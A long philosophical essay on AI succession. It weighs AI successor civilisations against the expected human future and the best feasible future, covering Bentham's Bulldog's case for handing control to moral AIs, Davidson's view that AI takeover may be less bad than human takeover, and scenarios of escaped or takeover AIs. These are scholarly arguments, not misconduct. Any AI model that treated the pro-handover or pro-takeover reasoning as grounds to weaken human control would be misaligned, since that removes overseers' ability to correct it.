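Most people who want children want them for their own reasons, and people in much of the world are having fewer. When humans create conscious beings in large numbers, they mostly do so to use them, above all for meat. People also tend to want nature left alone, even if a total utilitarian would rather change wild habitats to spare the animals in them from suffering, or build data centres there to run happy digital minds. Barnett knows of no country that has tried the drastic measures to raise birth rates that a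 strict total utilitarian might recommend. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if the fertility rate in the United States had never fallen below four children per woman, more than a billion people would live there today, which a total utilitarian might consider a large improvement.

If AI systems stayed under human control, Barnett expects people to spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Whether the AIs working for them were conscious would depend on which kind was cheaper, and he sees no reason for that to differ much in a world run by AIs. Unaligned AIs might not be very strange, because their developers would have trained them largely on human writing. They would share many human ideas about what matters, and some might care more about wellbeing in general than humans do.

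This claim is only about the total view. Barnett thinks aligning AI with human preferences is clearly good for people alive today and for anyone who wants the human species to survive.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied in the comments that Barnett was wrong about where value would come from. He expects the vast majority of it to come from agents who deliberately set out to create it, after much more reflection than anyone has done so far, and very little from the by-products of work and shopping. Suppose that 99 units of resources go to ordinary economic activity and produce one unit of wellbeing each, while a single unit goes to someone who wants to create the best lives possible and produces 10,000. The single unit then accounts for about 99% of all the value. If the real ratio is anything like this, it hardly matters that most humans aren't utilitarians, because the total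 depends mainly on how many of them would put resources into making good lives and how good those lives would be.

Greenblatt thinks that minority could do well under human control. If 10% of people wanted large amounts of computing power to create good lives and the other 90% mostly wanted status, the status-seekers might spend their money on land on Earth and sell their share of the computing power cheaply. Barnett answered that a selfish person's happiness is worth as much as anyone else's, so an AI that gave itself intense pleasure would add real value too. Greenblatt replied that selfish beings have no reason to create more beings. Ten billion extremely happy humans would be very few compared with the number the same resources could support.

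If deliberate effort is what counts, the comparison depends on whether humans or AIs would make more of it, and Greenblatt favours humans. He expects thoughtful people to end up with views fairly close to his own, and AIs to come out of training with complicated and slightly warped goals. Even an AI that wanted to create good experiences might disagree with him about which are best, and by his standards it could easily get only a hundredth as much value from the same computing power. He summarised this opinion without arguing for it in detail.

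Another critic supported the same conclusion with a simple model. Imagine a million possible sets of values, of which humans hold 1,000, all with equal influence. Total utilitarianism is one of the thousand, so under human control it gets 1/1,000 of the resources. Now imagine that unaligned AIs also hold 1,000 of the million, drawn at random. The chance that total utilitarianism is among them is 1,000/1,000,000, and if it is, it again gets 1/1,000. Its expected share is

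1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

a thousand times less than under humans. The model shows why it helps to keep values that we know include the right one. The factor of a thousand, however, comes from the assumption that AIs draw their values at random, which is what Barnett denies when he points out that they learn from human writing.

Barnett also asked whether his critics were equally worried about their grandchildren. He argued that nobody knows what values later generations will hold, and that utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago, so it may be fragile among humans too. One critic agreed that a future generation with terrible values would be a disaster, but expected to share far more with future humans than with AIs.

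Much of this dispute depends on what moral views humans and AIs would reach after reflection. If humans, AIs and any other thinking beings would reach roughly the same view, a reflective AI civilisation would do about as well as a human one. If they would remain as divided as before, the only advantage of human control is that people with the right values already hold some of the power. Human control is clearly better if reflection would lead humans to a shared view that AIs don't reach, which is close to what Greenblatt expects. The Forethought essay considers this less plausible than many people do. If very few possible futures are great, shared human nature isn't precise enough to lead everyone to aim for one of them. Something outside human nature, such as the force of the arguments, would have to lead people to do so, and it might lead AIs to do so too.

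### Handing over to AIs that think about morality

Greenblatt noticed a surprising consequence of Barnett's view. If humans and unaligned AIs would both leave most of the possible value unrealised, there is a lot to gain from giving most resources to a third party, an AI successor carefully built to have moral views that people can broadly accept. Bentham's Bulldog (Matthew Adelstein, according to Forethought) argues for something like this.

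He thinks AIs could surpass humans in virtue, intelligence and speed. Evolution was not directed at making us good, whereas developers can try to make AIs as honest and compassionate as they like. AIs could also work out how to share out space without wasting most of it on competition, and could make decisions that arise too fast for any human to handle. He thinks people's main failing is a lack of interest. Those who conclude that eating meat is wrong, or that they should give away most of their money, rarely act on it.

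Bentham's Bulldog divides possible futures into three kinds. In an optimal world, civilisation pursues the right values. In a compromise world, it pursues a fair bargain between reasonable moral views. If half of all people would be total utilitarians after careful reflection, for example, that view would get half the votes in an imagined parliament of moral theories. In an unguided world, nobody aims at any particular moral view, much as today. He guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal one, and an unguided world less than 10% of the value of a compromise one. Multiplying these together puts an unguided world below

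0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01,

or 1% of the optimal one. He expects a well-executed handoff to lead to an optimal world if there are moral truths to discover and to a compromise world if there are not. Without a handoff, he expects an unguided world.

On these guesses, a handoff could fail more often than it succeeded and still beat the default, as long as the failures weren't much worse than extinction. But this conclusion depends almost entirely on the guesses, and the one about humans is lower than MacAskill's 5–10%. Part of the difference is that MacAskill's figure is an average, which a few excellent futures can raise, while Bentham's Bulldog describes what he expects to happen. But MacAskill abandoned his own earlier figure of less than 1% largely because trade could let a minority with good values secure much of what it wanted, even if nobody directed the future as a whole. Bentham's Bulldog is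 also enthusiastic about deals, and suggests that humans keep the solar system while wise AIs manage the distant galaxies. He counts such deals in favour of a handoff, but similar deals between humans would improve the default too.

Bentham's Bulldog argues against keeping humans in charge with the same wise AIs as advisers. He compares this arrangement to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would usually be right when the two disagreed. He also thinks people would reject the advice they most needed, because they have already made the moral improvements they found easy to accept. Those that remain are likely to be unwelcome, such as taking the suffering of wild animals seriously.

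This counts against human control, but it is also a problem for his own proposal, because the people who would ignore an AI's moral advice also have to build the AI, judge whether it is good at philosophy and agree to obey it. Bentham's Bulldog answers that we already leave the future to generations whose values will differ from ours, and that the AIs' greater ability would give people strong reasons to hand over control anyway. Those are reasons to expect a handoff, but they don't ensure that it goes to the right kind of AI. In an interview with Moorhouse for Forethought, he discusses how people might reject moral reasoning that seems weird to them and so lock in something mediocre. Developers who rejected such reasoning would produce an AI with roughly their own moral limits, so the outcome of a handoff would differ less from the default.

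An attempted handoff could also fail. Bentham's Bulldog requires evidence beforehand that the successor is trustworthy, which removes some of the risk. But if that evidence is unreliable, we should compare the expected human future with an average over good and bad handoffs.

### Human takeover and AI takeover

A seizure of power by one person or a small group may be among the worst human futures. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that a seizure of power by AI would be less bad.

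Davidson begins by comparing the average AI with the average human, and thinks the AI would be better. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AI systems for being kind and honest. Developers can also watch a system in training far more closely than any society watches its members. He found the models of early 2025 nicer and more patient than most people.

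But the AI that seizes power isn't the average one, which makes the comparison difficult. We know much less about what future AIs will be like than about what humans are like, and this greater uncertainty makes the AIs that take over look worse. Suppose we score agents on how good their values are, and human scores are spread evenly from 3 to 7 and AI scores from 0 to 12. The average AI, at 6, is better than the average human, at 5. But if only agents below 4 would take over, the humans who did so would average 3.5 and the AIs only 2.

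Davidson thinks this picture is too simple. Whether an agent seizes power depends more on how much it respects rules and other people's rights than on how good its long-term aims are. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but it would be weaker evidence that they had failed to give it decent aims. Humans who seize power are likely to be unusually self-absorbed and ruthless, and some would be sadistic or vengeful, which seems less likely in an AI. A human ruler might also make enormous blunders that a very intelligent AI would avoid, although one who listened to AI advice could avoid them too.

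Davidson gives one serious reason for doubt. Developers are likely to train future AIs more and more on automated tasks that are scored on getting things done, with no credit for kindness. Such an AI might learn to do only what its task strictly requires, and if it took over, it might use the future for something with almost no value. He still expects some of the training in kindness to have an effect, but the conclusion depends on how much would survive, which is a guess.

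Even if he is right, a human takeover is only one of the futures in the average. Suppose a human dictatorship would be worth 0.01, any other human future 0.08 on average, and an AI takeover 0.02. The AI takeover is better than the dictatorship. With a 10% chance of dictatorship, though, the expected human future is

0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.08 = 0.073,

and the AI takeover is much worse than that. With a 90% chance of dictatorship, the expected human future falls to 0.017, slightly below the AI takeover.

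## Comparing the successor with the best future humanity could achieve

A successor passes this comparison only if its future has most of the value that was possible. Suppose an AI civilisation worth 0.3 on the value scale takes over. Trillions of its members might live happily for billions of years, and its future would be better than both an empty universe and the future MacAskill expects from humans. But 70% of the possible value would be permanently lost. Someone who judges the outcome against the best feasible future can call that loss a catastrophe and still accept that the AIs have good lives.

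Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as one about as good as the 99.99th percentile of possible futures. If 10,000 futures were drawn at random, with likelier ones turning up more often, the best feasible future would be about as good as the best one drawn. This definition excludes better futures that are possible in principle but even less likely. The natural pass mark for a successor is 0.5, where a mostly-great future begins, rather than the 0.9 needed for a near-best one.

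Even a threshold of 0.5 is demanding, because on the value scale any successor worth less is worse than a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. That is hard to accept about a large and happy civilisation. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that it isn't intuitively obvious, but they conclude that many futures we would think wonderful fall below that threshold.

### Why a wonderful future could score low

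Their main example, which they call common-sense utopia, is the free and peaceful society of a hundred billion happy people described earlier. Nature has also recovered there, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer.

Something could be badly wrong with this world even if it is difficult to see what, because people have often failed to see what was badly wrong with their own. Since farming began, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and often even the victims didn't recognise these as wrongs. Many moral views also imply that a disaster is happening now. Opponents of abortion point to over 70 million abortions a year, while people who care equally about everyone in the world point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Whichever of these views is right, most people carry on as though nothing were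 seriously wrong.

Common-sense utopia could have flaws of this kind because nobody in it would have a reason to complain. Its inhabitants might have misunderstood wellbeing, for instance, and spent their resources on the wrong kinds of lives. They might also have divided space badly. Letting whoever arrives first keep a galaxy could leave a few grasping people with most galaxies, while equal shares may give much of space to people who have no use for it. Some environmentalists would rather nobody settled other star systems.

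Often there is no safe choice. If people own digital beings as they now own software, those beings could be much worse off than they need to be, or owning them might be wrong however happy they are. Giving digital beings the vote instead could lead to AI succession, and on moral views that give special importance to human values, that could mean losing almost everything worthwhile.

### Value as a product

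Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that these issues may combine by multiplication. Suppose the value of a future depends on ten things, each scored from 0 to 1, and a civilisation scores 0.9 on all of them. Its value is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

about a third of what a flawless civilisation would achieve, although every one of its scores looks excellent. A single bad score does even more damage. With nine perfect scores and one of 0.1, the average is still 0.91, but the product is 0.1. A person's life can go wrong in a similar way, when someone with money, friends and a good job has severe depression.

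Moorhouse and MacAskill also try scoring each factor independently at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. With five factors, the average future is worth 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than about 0.034. They put the best feasible future at 0.48, though here they define it as the 99.9th percentile. At the 99.99th percentile, it would be worth about 0.64, and only about 0.6% of futures would be worth at least half as much.

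This is a toy model, and the result depends heavily on the factors being independent. A civilisation that reasons well about one moral question might reason well about the others. If all five scores were always equal, the average future would be worth 1/6, or about 0.17, and about 13% of futures would be mostly-great. People who favour handing over to morally reflective AIs are in effect relying on such a link, since they expect an AI that is good at moral philosophy to get many things right at once. But one deep mistake could also lead an AI to many related errors.

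The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, because no factor can fall below 0. A civilisation that did everything else well but tormented its digital workers could easily be worth less than nothing. Allowing negative scores wouldn't fix this, because two of them multiply to a positive number, so a civilisation with two terrible flaws would look good. Including terrible futures in some better way would lower the average a great deal but barely change the best feasible future, which depends only on the top of the range.

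### Which moral views make the target wide

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if, on that view, mostly-great futures are very unlikely unless people try harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome. They suggest a chance below 1% as a rough threshold for "very unlikely". On an "easygoing" view, a wide range of futures would be good enough.

On views where value grows in proportion to the resources used well, few futures come close to the best one. Our civilisation could reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible. A society that spread everywhere would also have to use its resources in nearly the best way. On these views, each parcel of matter and energy contributes separately, so there is some best way to use a parcel, and the best future repeats it as often as possible.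 That use might be a planet with a long history or a moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If nearly every other use is less than half as good, a successor that filled the cosmos with pleasant but second-rate lives would probably achieve less than half of what was possible.

Alternatively, value may level off. Hardly anyone would give up a common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something better and a 99.9% chance of extinction, which suggests that such a utopia already has a large part of the value of the best achievable future. If so, a fairly modest AI civilisation might meet this standard.

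But a ceiling on value doesn't necessarily make the target wide. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, including any aliens, our civilisation probably changes the total only slightly. A short stretch of a curve is almost a straight line, so in practice value would still grow in proportion to resources. We could avoid this by putting the ceiling on the difference our civilisation makes instead. Whether the target is wide would then depend on how we combine good and bad things.

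Suppose we total happiness and misery separately, apply the curve to each total, and subtract. If one solar system of happiness reaches half the maximum positive value, one solar system of equally intense misery reaches half the maximum negative value. A civilisation that filled some 10²² star systems with happiness would then lose half its value if a single one filled with misery. A successor with a tiny, forgotten underclass living in such misery would therefore fail the comparison with the best feasible future.

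Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the curve makes the target wide, because enough happiness can then make up for a great deal of misery. But a million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery might cancel out exactly, leaving a future no better than extinction. Adding common-sense utopia around one more star would then make the whole future mostly-great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this strange consequence counts heavily against the view, and they conclude that the target is probably narrow.

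Someone unsure which view is right might give equal weight to one on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 and two on which it is worth 0.8. The average is about 0.53, just above the pass mark. However, this average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this way of averaging, that discovery would have been a reason to cut the weight of the view on which size matters most to less than a billionth of what it had been. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this absurd. On the methods they find more plausible, fussy views count for more, so the successor has to do better.

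### Yudkowsky on fragile values

The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2009) claims in *Value is Fragile* that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by values inherited, reliably and in detail, from human morality, including our standards for revising it.

Yudkowsky imagines minds that lack just one human value. A mind without our dislike of repetition might find a single superb experience and replay it forever. One that cared about feelings, but not about what they referred to, would enjoy the sense of having made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Another might place no value on conscious experience and make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure this is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose loss alone could ruin the future, but he doesn't think this is true of every value.

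Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent successor wouldn't necessarily learn to get bored, even though boredom is useful. An efficient agent would explore only until it found a good enough option and would then stick to it. Wanting novelty for its own sake is a quirk of human evolution, and an agent without that desire wouldn't notice that anything was missing or try to put it right.

Yudkowsky doesn't need the successor to resemble us. He would welcome a galactic civilisation of strange beings with pleasures he can't imagine, which he says is what the future looks like if things go right. But he argues that the wish for a varied and surprising universe is itself a human value, so a successor that lacked it would have no reason to create one. On his view, an AI that really had inherited our values could be an acceptable successor.

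The essay only outlines an argument. Yudkowsky says the full defence relies on about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts. How convincing his examples are also depends on what one thinks is good. On a hedonist view, a mind that replays the best possible experience for ever is doing almost exactly what it should. It might even be the "best use of a parcel" that, on the views in the last section, we should repeat everywhere.

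If values are this fragile, humans have reason to worry about each other's values too. The argument counts against AIs in particular only if humans' values would end up much closer to one another than AIs' values would to humans'. Barnett and Greenblatt disagree about whether they would. Even if Barnett is right that AIs pick up many human values from human writing, AIs could copy those values imperfectly and miss a crucial one.

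### Lost potential and existential catastrophe

Many people use the best-feasible baseline without naming it when they talk about existential catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risk covers both the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" and the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Both definitions depend on what could have happened, so a takeover can be an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi give the example of a misaligned AI that creates a future of almost no value but keeps humans alive, much as we conserve giant pandas.

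Both definitions extend beyond our species. Convergence Analysis' *are existential risks just about humanity* quotes both philosophers on this point. Bostrom sees no reason to think that a biological species is what we ought to value, so it need not be a catastrophe if our descendants stopped being *Homo sapiens*. Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, but he says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to.

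Both definitions therefore leave room for AI successors, though not the same ones. An AI that turned the galaxies into paperclips would be a catastrophe under either definition. It might count as intelligent life from Earth, but it would end the potential for desirable development, and it wouldn't be part of Ord's "humanity" because it wouldn't respond to moral reasons. A civilisation of clever, contented AIs that never responded to moral arguments is a less clear case. Under Bostrom's definition, they would continue Earth's intelligent life, so the verdict depends on how desirable their future would be. Under Ord's, they seem to fall outside humanity, so humanity's potential would be lost even if they were happy, although he also says that the wellbeing of other creatures counts.

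An AI that responded to moral reasons but felt nothing would raise a different problem. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) says that replacing humans need not be a catastrophe if whatever replaces us is also intelligent and sentient. She adds in a footnote that even an AI without feelings might be acceptable if it created many beings with good lives.

MacAskill and Assadi consider the principle that we should maximise the chance that "human-originating civilization" survives. They point out that this would give no reason to work on AI alignment, because an AI civilisation would still have originated with humans even if it had killed them all. A definition based on lost potential avoids this result because it also depends on what the survivors make of the future.

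"Potential" can also mean something less demanding than the best feasible future. One of Greaves's candidate definitions of an existential catastrophe is an event that loses a large fraction of the value of humanity's future, measured by what would be lost if humanity died out painlessly now. This compares the event with the future that would otherwise have happened. If the human future would have been worth 0.08 and a successor's is worth 0.06, the loss is a quarter, far less bad than extinction. Compared with a best feasible future worth 1, the same successor loses 94%. Greaves suggests, without claiming to prove it, that a definition in terms of potential is equivalent to one in terms of expected value when potential is understood in the best way. If she is right, someone who calls a takeover an existential catastrophe may be comparing it with the expected human future.

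### Futures between worthless and near-best

Bostrom suggested a rule of thumb called Maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. This works well if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best. In a paper for Forethought, MacAskill and Assadi call that assumption Dichotomy and reject it.

One argument for Dichotomy is that any reasonably good civilisation would gradually become an excellent one. But Forethought's *Against Maxipok* points out that power might end up with one immortal dictator, who could be an uploaded human or an AI. The dictator might learn what was good and not care, or deliberately avoid hearing the arguments.

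Another argument is that there is a low limit to how good a future can be, so almost any civilisation that lasts will get close to it. MacAskill and Assadi reply that there is no similar limit to how bad a future can be. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad, so the value of futures could vary enormously below zero.

The most interesting argument is that the best use of resources is so good that everything else is worth almost nothing by comparison. The value of a civilisation's future would then depend almost entirely on whether it makes "valorium", a term for whatever creates the most value per unit of resources. There is a little evidence for this. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least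 twice as intense as their second most intense.

On the other hand, sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and pleasure may do the same. If we could choose between ten years as good as the best moments of our lives and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible, with ten years that are neither good nor bad otherwise, most of us would probably take the guaranteed years. This suggests that we don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than our own best. But we didn't evolve to be happy, and other minds might be capable of much greater happiness. MacAskill and Assadi remain undecided.

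Even if valorium exists, different groups could divide up space. Suppose AIs with the right values controlled 30% of the reachable galaxies, and other AIs used the rest for things of almost no value. The future would be worth about 0.3, which is neither worthless nor near-best. I think this is the decisive objection, because it doesn't depend on settling how good the best experiences could be.

MacAskill and Assadi show that, when futures can vary this much, aiming only to avoid catastrophe can do harm. In their example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the whole future 5% less valuable. If the future without it is worth 1 unit when humanity survives, the choice is between

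0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

Maxipok favours the government, although it is the worse option.

A future can score near 0 and still be wonderful. If common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001, that is only because the best feasible future is so much better. Common-sense utopia would still contain real joy, freedom and friendship, and it would be vastly better than the world today. On the same view, a successor worth 0.001 would be ten times as good as common-sense utopia. We can't tell from that score whether it would be a grey world of machines.

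### If humans would fail too

MacAskill's estimates imply that humans would probably fall short of the best feasible future too. A successor's shortfall alone therefore doesn't show that humans should stay in charge.

A defender of the standard could reply that humans in control would at least keep a chance of reaching it. Suppose they have a 5% chance of a future worth 0.9 and will otherwise produce one worth 0.04. Their expected future is worth

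0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.083.

A successor certain to be worth 0.1 is slightly better than the expected human future, at 0.083, but it ends the only chance of a near-best future. That loss is probably not a further reason to reject the successor, because the 0.083 already includes that chance. Anyone who gives the chance extra weight has to explain why a small chance of a superb future should count for more than it adds to the average.

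The reply also assumes that the successor's future is fixed. An AI civilisation that kept examining its values might have a chance of reaching a near-best future, perhaps a better chance than ours. The worry is more serious for a successor that couldn't change. AI systems can copy themselves exactly and check later versions against stored originals, so MacAskill and Assadi think they could keep the same goals, or enforce the same constitution, almost indefinitely.

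### Feasible for whom?

The best feasible future is a percentile, so it depends on how people are likely to behave as well as on what is physically possible. Suppose the only route to a superb future is for the major powers to agree on how to share space before anyone settles it. If the chance of this is 1 in 5,000, the superb future is likely enough to meet the 1-in-10,000 threshold, and it sets the standard with a score of 1. If relations worsen and the chance falls to 1 in 50,000, the superb future no longer meets the threshold. The next-best future, perhaps a tenth as good, then gets the score of 1. A successor that used to score 0.08 now scores 0.8, not because it has improved but because humans have become less likely to cooperate.

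One way to avoid this is to say in advance how much cooperation to assume. A future that needs every government to act together may be feasible for humanity, but no single company or country can bring it about. Blaming a developer for falling short of it would be unfair, although the world might still have lost something enormous.

The best feasible future might not have to be a human one. *No Easy Eutopia* describes it as a future that humanity would achieve, but humanity might achieve it by building good AI systems and handing over to them. Even without a handover, most of its inhabitants might be artificial. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes how mass-produced digital minds could collectively gain vast benefits from fairly small amounts of resources, and how individual ones might benefit far more than any human. On the total view, a future that left them out would probably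 waste most of its potential. The same paper warns that naively respecting their interests could be disastrous for humanity, so the future with the most wellbeing might not be one that many humans would choose.

Humans could in principle keep the final say over a civilisation in which digital minds vastly outnumbered them. But if AIs would make better decisions than humans, the best feasible future is itself a case of AI succession. The comparison is then between one AI successor and a better one, and a future under human control could also fall short of that standard.

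Someone who wants to compare AIs with humans could count only futures that humans run. This can produce scores above 1. If the best human-run future is 60% as good as the best future of any kind, and a successor's is 75% as good, the successor scores

0.75 ÷ 0.6 = 1.25.

If human control of the future is valuable in itself, the best feasible future is much more likely to be run by humans, and an AI successor would start at a disadvantage. But this disadvantage comes from the value placed on human control, and people who use this baseline would still have to defend that value.

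## Which comparison fits which decision

The right baseline depends on the decision. A government considering a handover needs to know what it would be giving up, while an engineer designing a successor needs to know how good a successor could be. A baseline can be an option, meaning a future that someone could choose instead, or a benchmark, meaning a standard for judging what happens. A runner deciding which of two races to enter is comparing options. When she compares her time with the world record, she is using a benchmark, and running slower than the record doesn't mean she was wrong to race.

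The expected human future measures how good it would be, on average, to keep humans in control, which is usually the option that a handover gives up.

The best feasible future is normally a benchmark rather than an option, because keeping humans in control isn't enough to achieve it. It would become an option only for a group able to bring it about, such as a very powerful and unusually wise coalition of governments. "Feasible" is ambiguous partly because it doesn't specify how much cooperation to assume.

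### When an empty universe is an option

An empty universe is an option only when humans are likely to die out anyway, as in the earlier case of the unstoppable asteroid. In *Human Extinction and AI*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) think we should prevent human extinction, but they propose preparing AI successors in case a disaster such as an uncontrollable pandemic kills everyone. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their paper, compares the proposal to an insurance policy and raises the objection that the effort might be better spent on avoiding extinction.

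The relevant option changes between buying this insurance and using it. Once humans are doomed, the alternative to launching the successors is an empty universe. When people decide whether to pay for the successors, the alternative is a human civilisation with more to spend on its own protection. Suppose there is a 20% chance that humans die out, and the successors, launched only in that case, would be worth 0.02 on the value scale. Preparing them adds

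0.2 × 0.02 = 0.004

to the expected value of the future. If a surviving human civilisation would be worth 0.1, spending the same resources on prevention would be better only if it cut the risk of extinction by more than four percentage points.

The insurance would be worth less if the successors might be unconscious. The commentary asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a kind of sleepwalker, even one who played the piano brilliantly. The insurance would also be poor protection against AI itself, because a rogue superintelligence might take the successors' computers for its own purposes, and any friendly AI strong enough to defend the successors could probably have saved the humans too.

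### Permitting a handover now

Someone deciding whether to permit a handover should compare it with the expected human future, because that is what the handover would end. An empty universe is too low a standard, since a handover to any civilisation with slightly more good in it than bad would pass, even if humans were about to do far better. Holding out for the best feasible future is too demanding. It could mean rejecting a handover that improved on anything humans were likely to achieve, and the rejection might not bring the best feasible future any closer.

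The most serious objection is that people could use their own bad intentions to justify a handover. Suppose the leaders of a powerful country plan to spend the next century exploiting digital minds. The expected human future is poor, largely because of them, so a mediocre successor looks better by comparison. But the leaders could drop the plan. They shouldn't treat their own conduct as fixed when it is one of the things they are deciding.

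This objection is much weaker against a small company that cannot change how governments behave. Decision-makers should therefore forecast what other people will do, but treat their own conduct as a choice. But a government's promise to behave better is worth little if the next government will probably break it.

### Ranking failures

When developers rank failures against an empty universe, they learn whether they would want more or less of each outcome. Suppose they could build in a limit that stops an escaped AI from leaving the solar system. The limit would prevent a great deal of harm if the AI's civilisation would contain more misery than happiness, but if its members would have good lives, it might prevent most of the good that could still come of the failure.

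The baseline doesn't affect how takeovers rank. Takeovers worth −0.1, 0.01 and 0.03 come in the same order whether we subtract 0, 0.08 or 1 from each. But developers can't tell from the order alone which takeovers are worse than an empty universe.

A more practical objection is that developers rarely choose only between failures. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a takeover worth 0.01, and the human future would otherwise be worth 0.08. Cutting the chance of takeover to 9% gains

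0.01 × (0.08 − 0.01) = 0.0007.

Raising the value of the takeover to 0.02, without making it less likely, gains

0.1 × (0.02 − 0.01) = 0.001.

Making a takeover less bad is slightly better here than reducing its risk. But if the human future would be worth 0.5, the same cut in risk gains 0.0049, nearly five times as much as making the takeover less bad. Developers therefore also need to consider the value of the expected human future when making this choice.

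### Setting a design target

People designing a successor should aim for the best feasible future. If humans would produce a future worth 0.08, a successor worth 0.09 would be an improvement, but stopping there would be strange if further work could produce one worth 0.9.

Deciding what to aim for involves more than removing human faults. Shiller, who argues that artificial beings should eventually replace us, considers the objection that imperfections make our lives better, perhaps because an achievement means little unless we could have failed. He replies that designers could include whatever imperfections turn out to be good for their creations, such as a limited lifespan or a tendency to fail in love. He thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if our own faults were the right ones, and points out that nobody feels lucky to be susceptible to cancer. Shiller also accepts that filling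 the Earth with identical creatures would lose something, however good their lives, but he thinks artificial beings could be much more varied than humans, who have similar bodies, goals and interests.

The danger of a high target is that it encourages gambling. Suppose one design would reliably produce a future worth 0.3, while another has a 40% chance of producing 0.9 and a 60% chance of producing −0.2. Only the riskier design could come close to the target, but its expected value is

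0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.24,

which is worse than 0.3. The target helps designers see what to improve, but they should choose between finished designs by expected value. They might also be wrong about which future is best, so they have reason to build a successor that can change its mind.

### Judging afterwards how much was lost

After an irreversible takeover, nobody can choose a different future, so every comparison is only a benchmark. The best feasible future is the natural benchmark for measuring everything that civilisation has missed. If that future is worth 1 and the successor's future is worth 0.05, the loss is 0.95.

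But the takeover may have caused only a small part of that loss. If humans would have produced a future worth 0.08, the takeover accounts for 0.03 of the loss, because humans would have missed the other 0.92 anyway. Judging the takeover's effect therefore requires the 0.03 rather than the total, which measures how far civilisation fell short of its potential.

Neither figure determines who is to blame. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagines a drunk driver who causes a crash in which you lose a leg. A year later, war breaks out, and you would have been conscripted and killed if you hadn't been injured. The driver is still to blame, because blame depends on the effects a person could have predicted. Similarly, historians might discover that, without an AI takeover, a nuclear war would have killed everyone a week later. The loss from the takeover would then be far smaller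 than anyone had thought, but developers who had recklessly allowed it would be no less to blame.

### The option of waiting

Humans could also stay in charge for now and hand over later. The expected-human baseline leaves this option out because it averages only the futures in which humans keep control. If a better successor could be built later, handing over today could be better than the expected human future and still worse than waiting, so beating that baseline isn't enough to justify an irreversible handover.

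Waiting lets people learn things that could change their choice, such as whether a proposed successor is conscious, or whether it only pretends to care about others. They can then hand over control or refuse, whereas handing it over now would commit them before they know. If nothing they could learn would change their choice, new information has no value for the decision, although they might still wait for a better design.

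This argument applies fully only to handovers that cannot be undone. If humans let an AI system run the courts for ten years and can take the job back, they learn how well it does without committing permanently. They need to check that they really could take the job back, though, because after a few decades there might be no experienced human judges left.

Each year of waiting also brings some risk that humans will die out, that a dictator will seize power or that a careless developer will lose control of an AI system. In the meantime, people may die of diseases that a more capable successor could have cured. And if one company waits, its rivals may not. If they are about to build something worse, the company may be choosing between its own successor and theirs.

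People might also wait forever, because next year's design will nearly always be a little better. To avoid this, they could compare the improvement they expect from another year with what they expect to lose in that year, and stop waiting once the loss is greater. Neither would be easy to estimate.

### The parallel with having a child

Prospective parents could ask whether a child's life would be worth living, whether it would be better than the life of the child they would otherwise have, or whether it would be the best life any child could have. These questions correspond to comparing a successor with an empty universe, the expected human future and the best feasible future, respectively.

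Parfit describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child and gives him a poor start in life, although his life is worth living. If she had waited several years, she could have given a child a much better start, but it would have been a different child, conceived from a different egg and sperm. She hasn't made her son worse off, because he would otherwise never have existed. This is an example of the non-identity problem, the difficulty of explaining what is wrong with a choice that leads to worse lives when the people living them would not otherwise have existed.

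He then imagines a second girl whose illness will make her sterile within a year. Her child gets the same poor start as the first girl's, but her choice is much harder to criticise because, unlike the first girl, she could not have waited.

A civilisation that could build a better successor later is like the girl who can wait, whereas an unstoppable asteroid would put it in the position of the girl who cannot. Creating a mediocre AI civilisation could be the wrong choice even if its members couldn't complain that their makers should have waited. A later design would have produced different minds, so they would have no such complaint as long as their lives were worth living.

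To explain why, Parfit suggests that an outcome is bad if the people in it have worse lives than other people could have had in their place. He tests this with two medical programmes. One would treat pregnant women, so that 1,000 children a year would be born without a handicap they would otherwise have had. The other would advise women to delay conception by at least two months, so that 1,000 children without the handicap would be born instead of 1,000 different children with it. Parfit is inclined to think the programmes equally worthwhile, though he admits that some people disagree and that he can't appeal to a familiar principle to persuade them.

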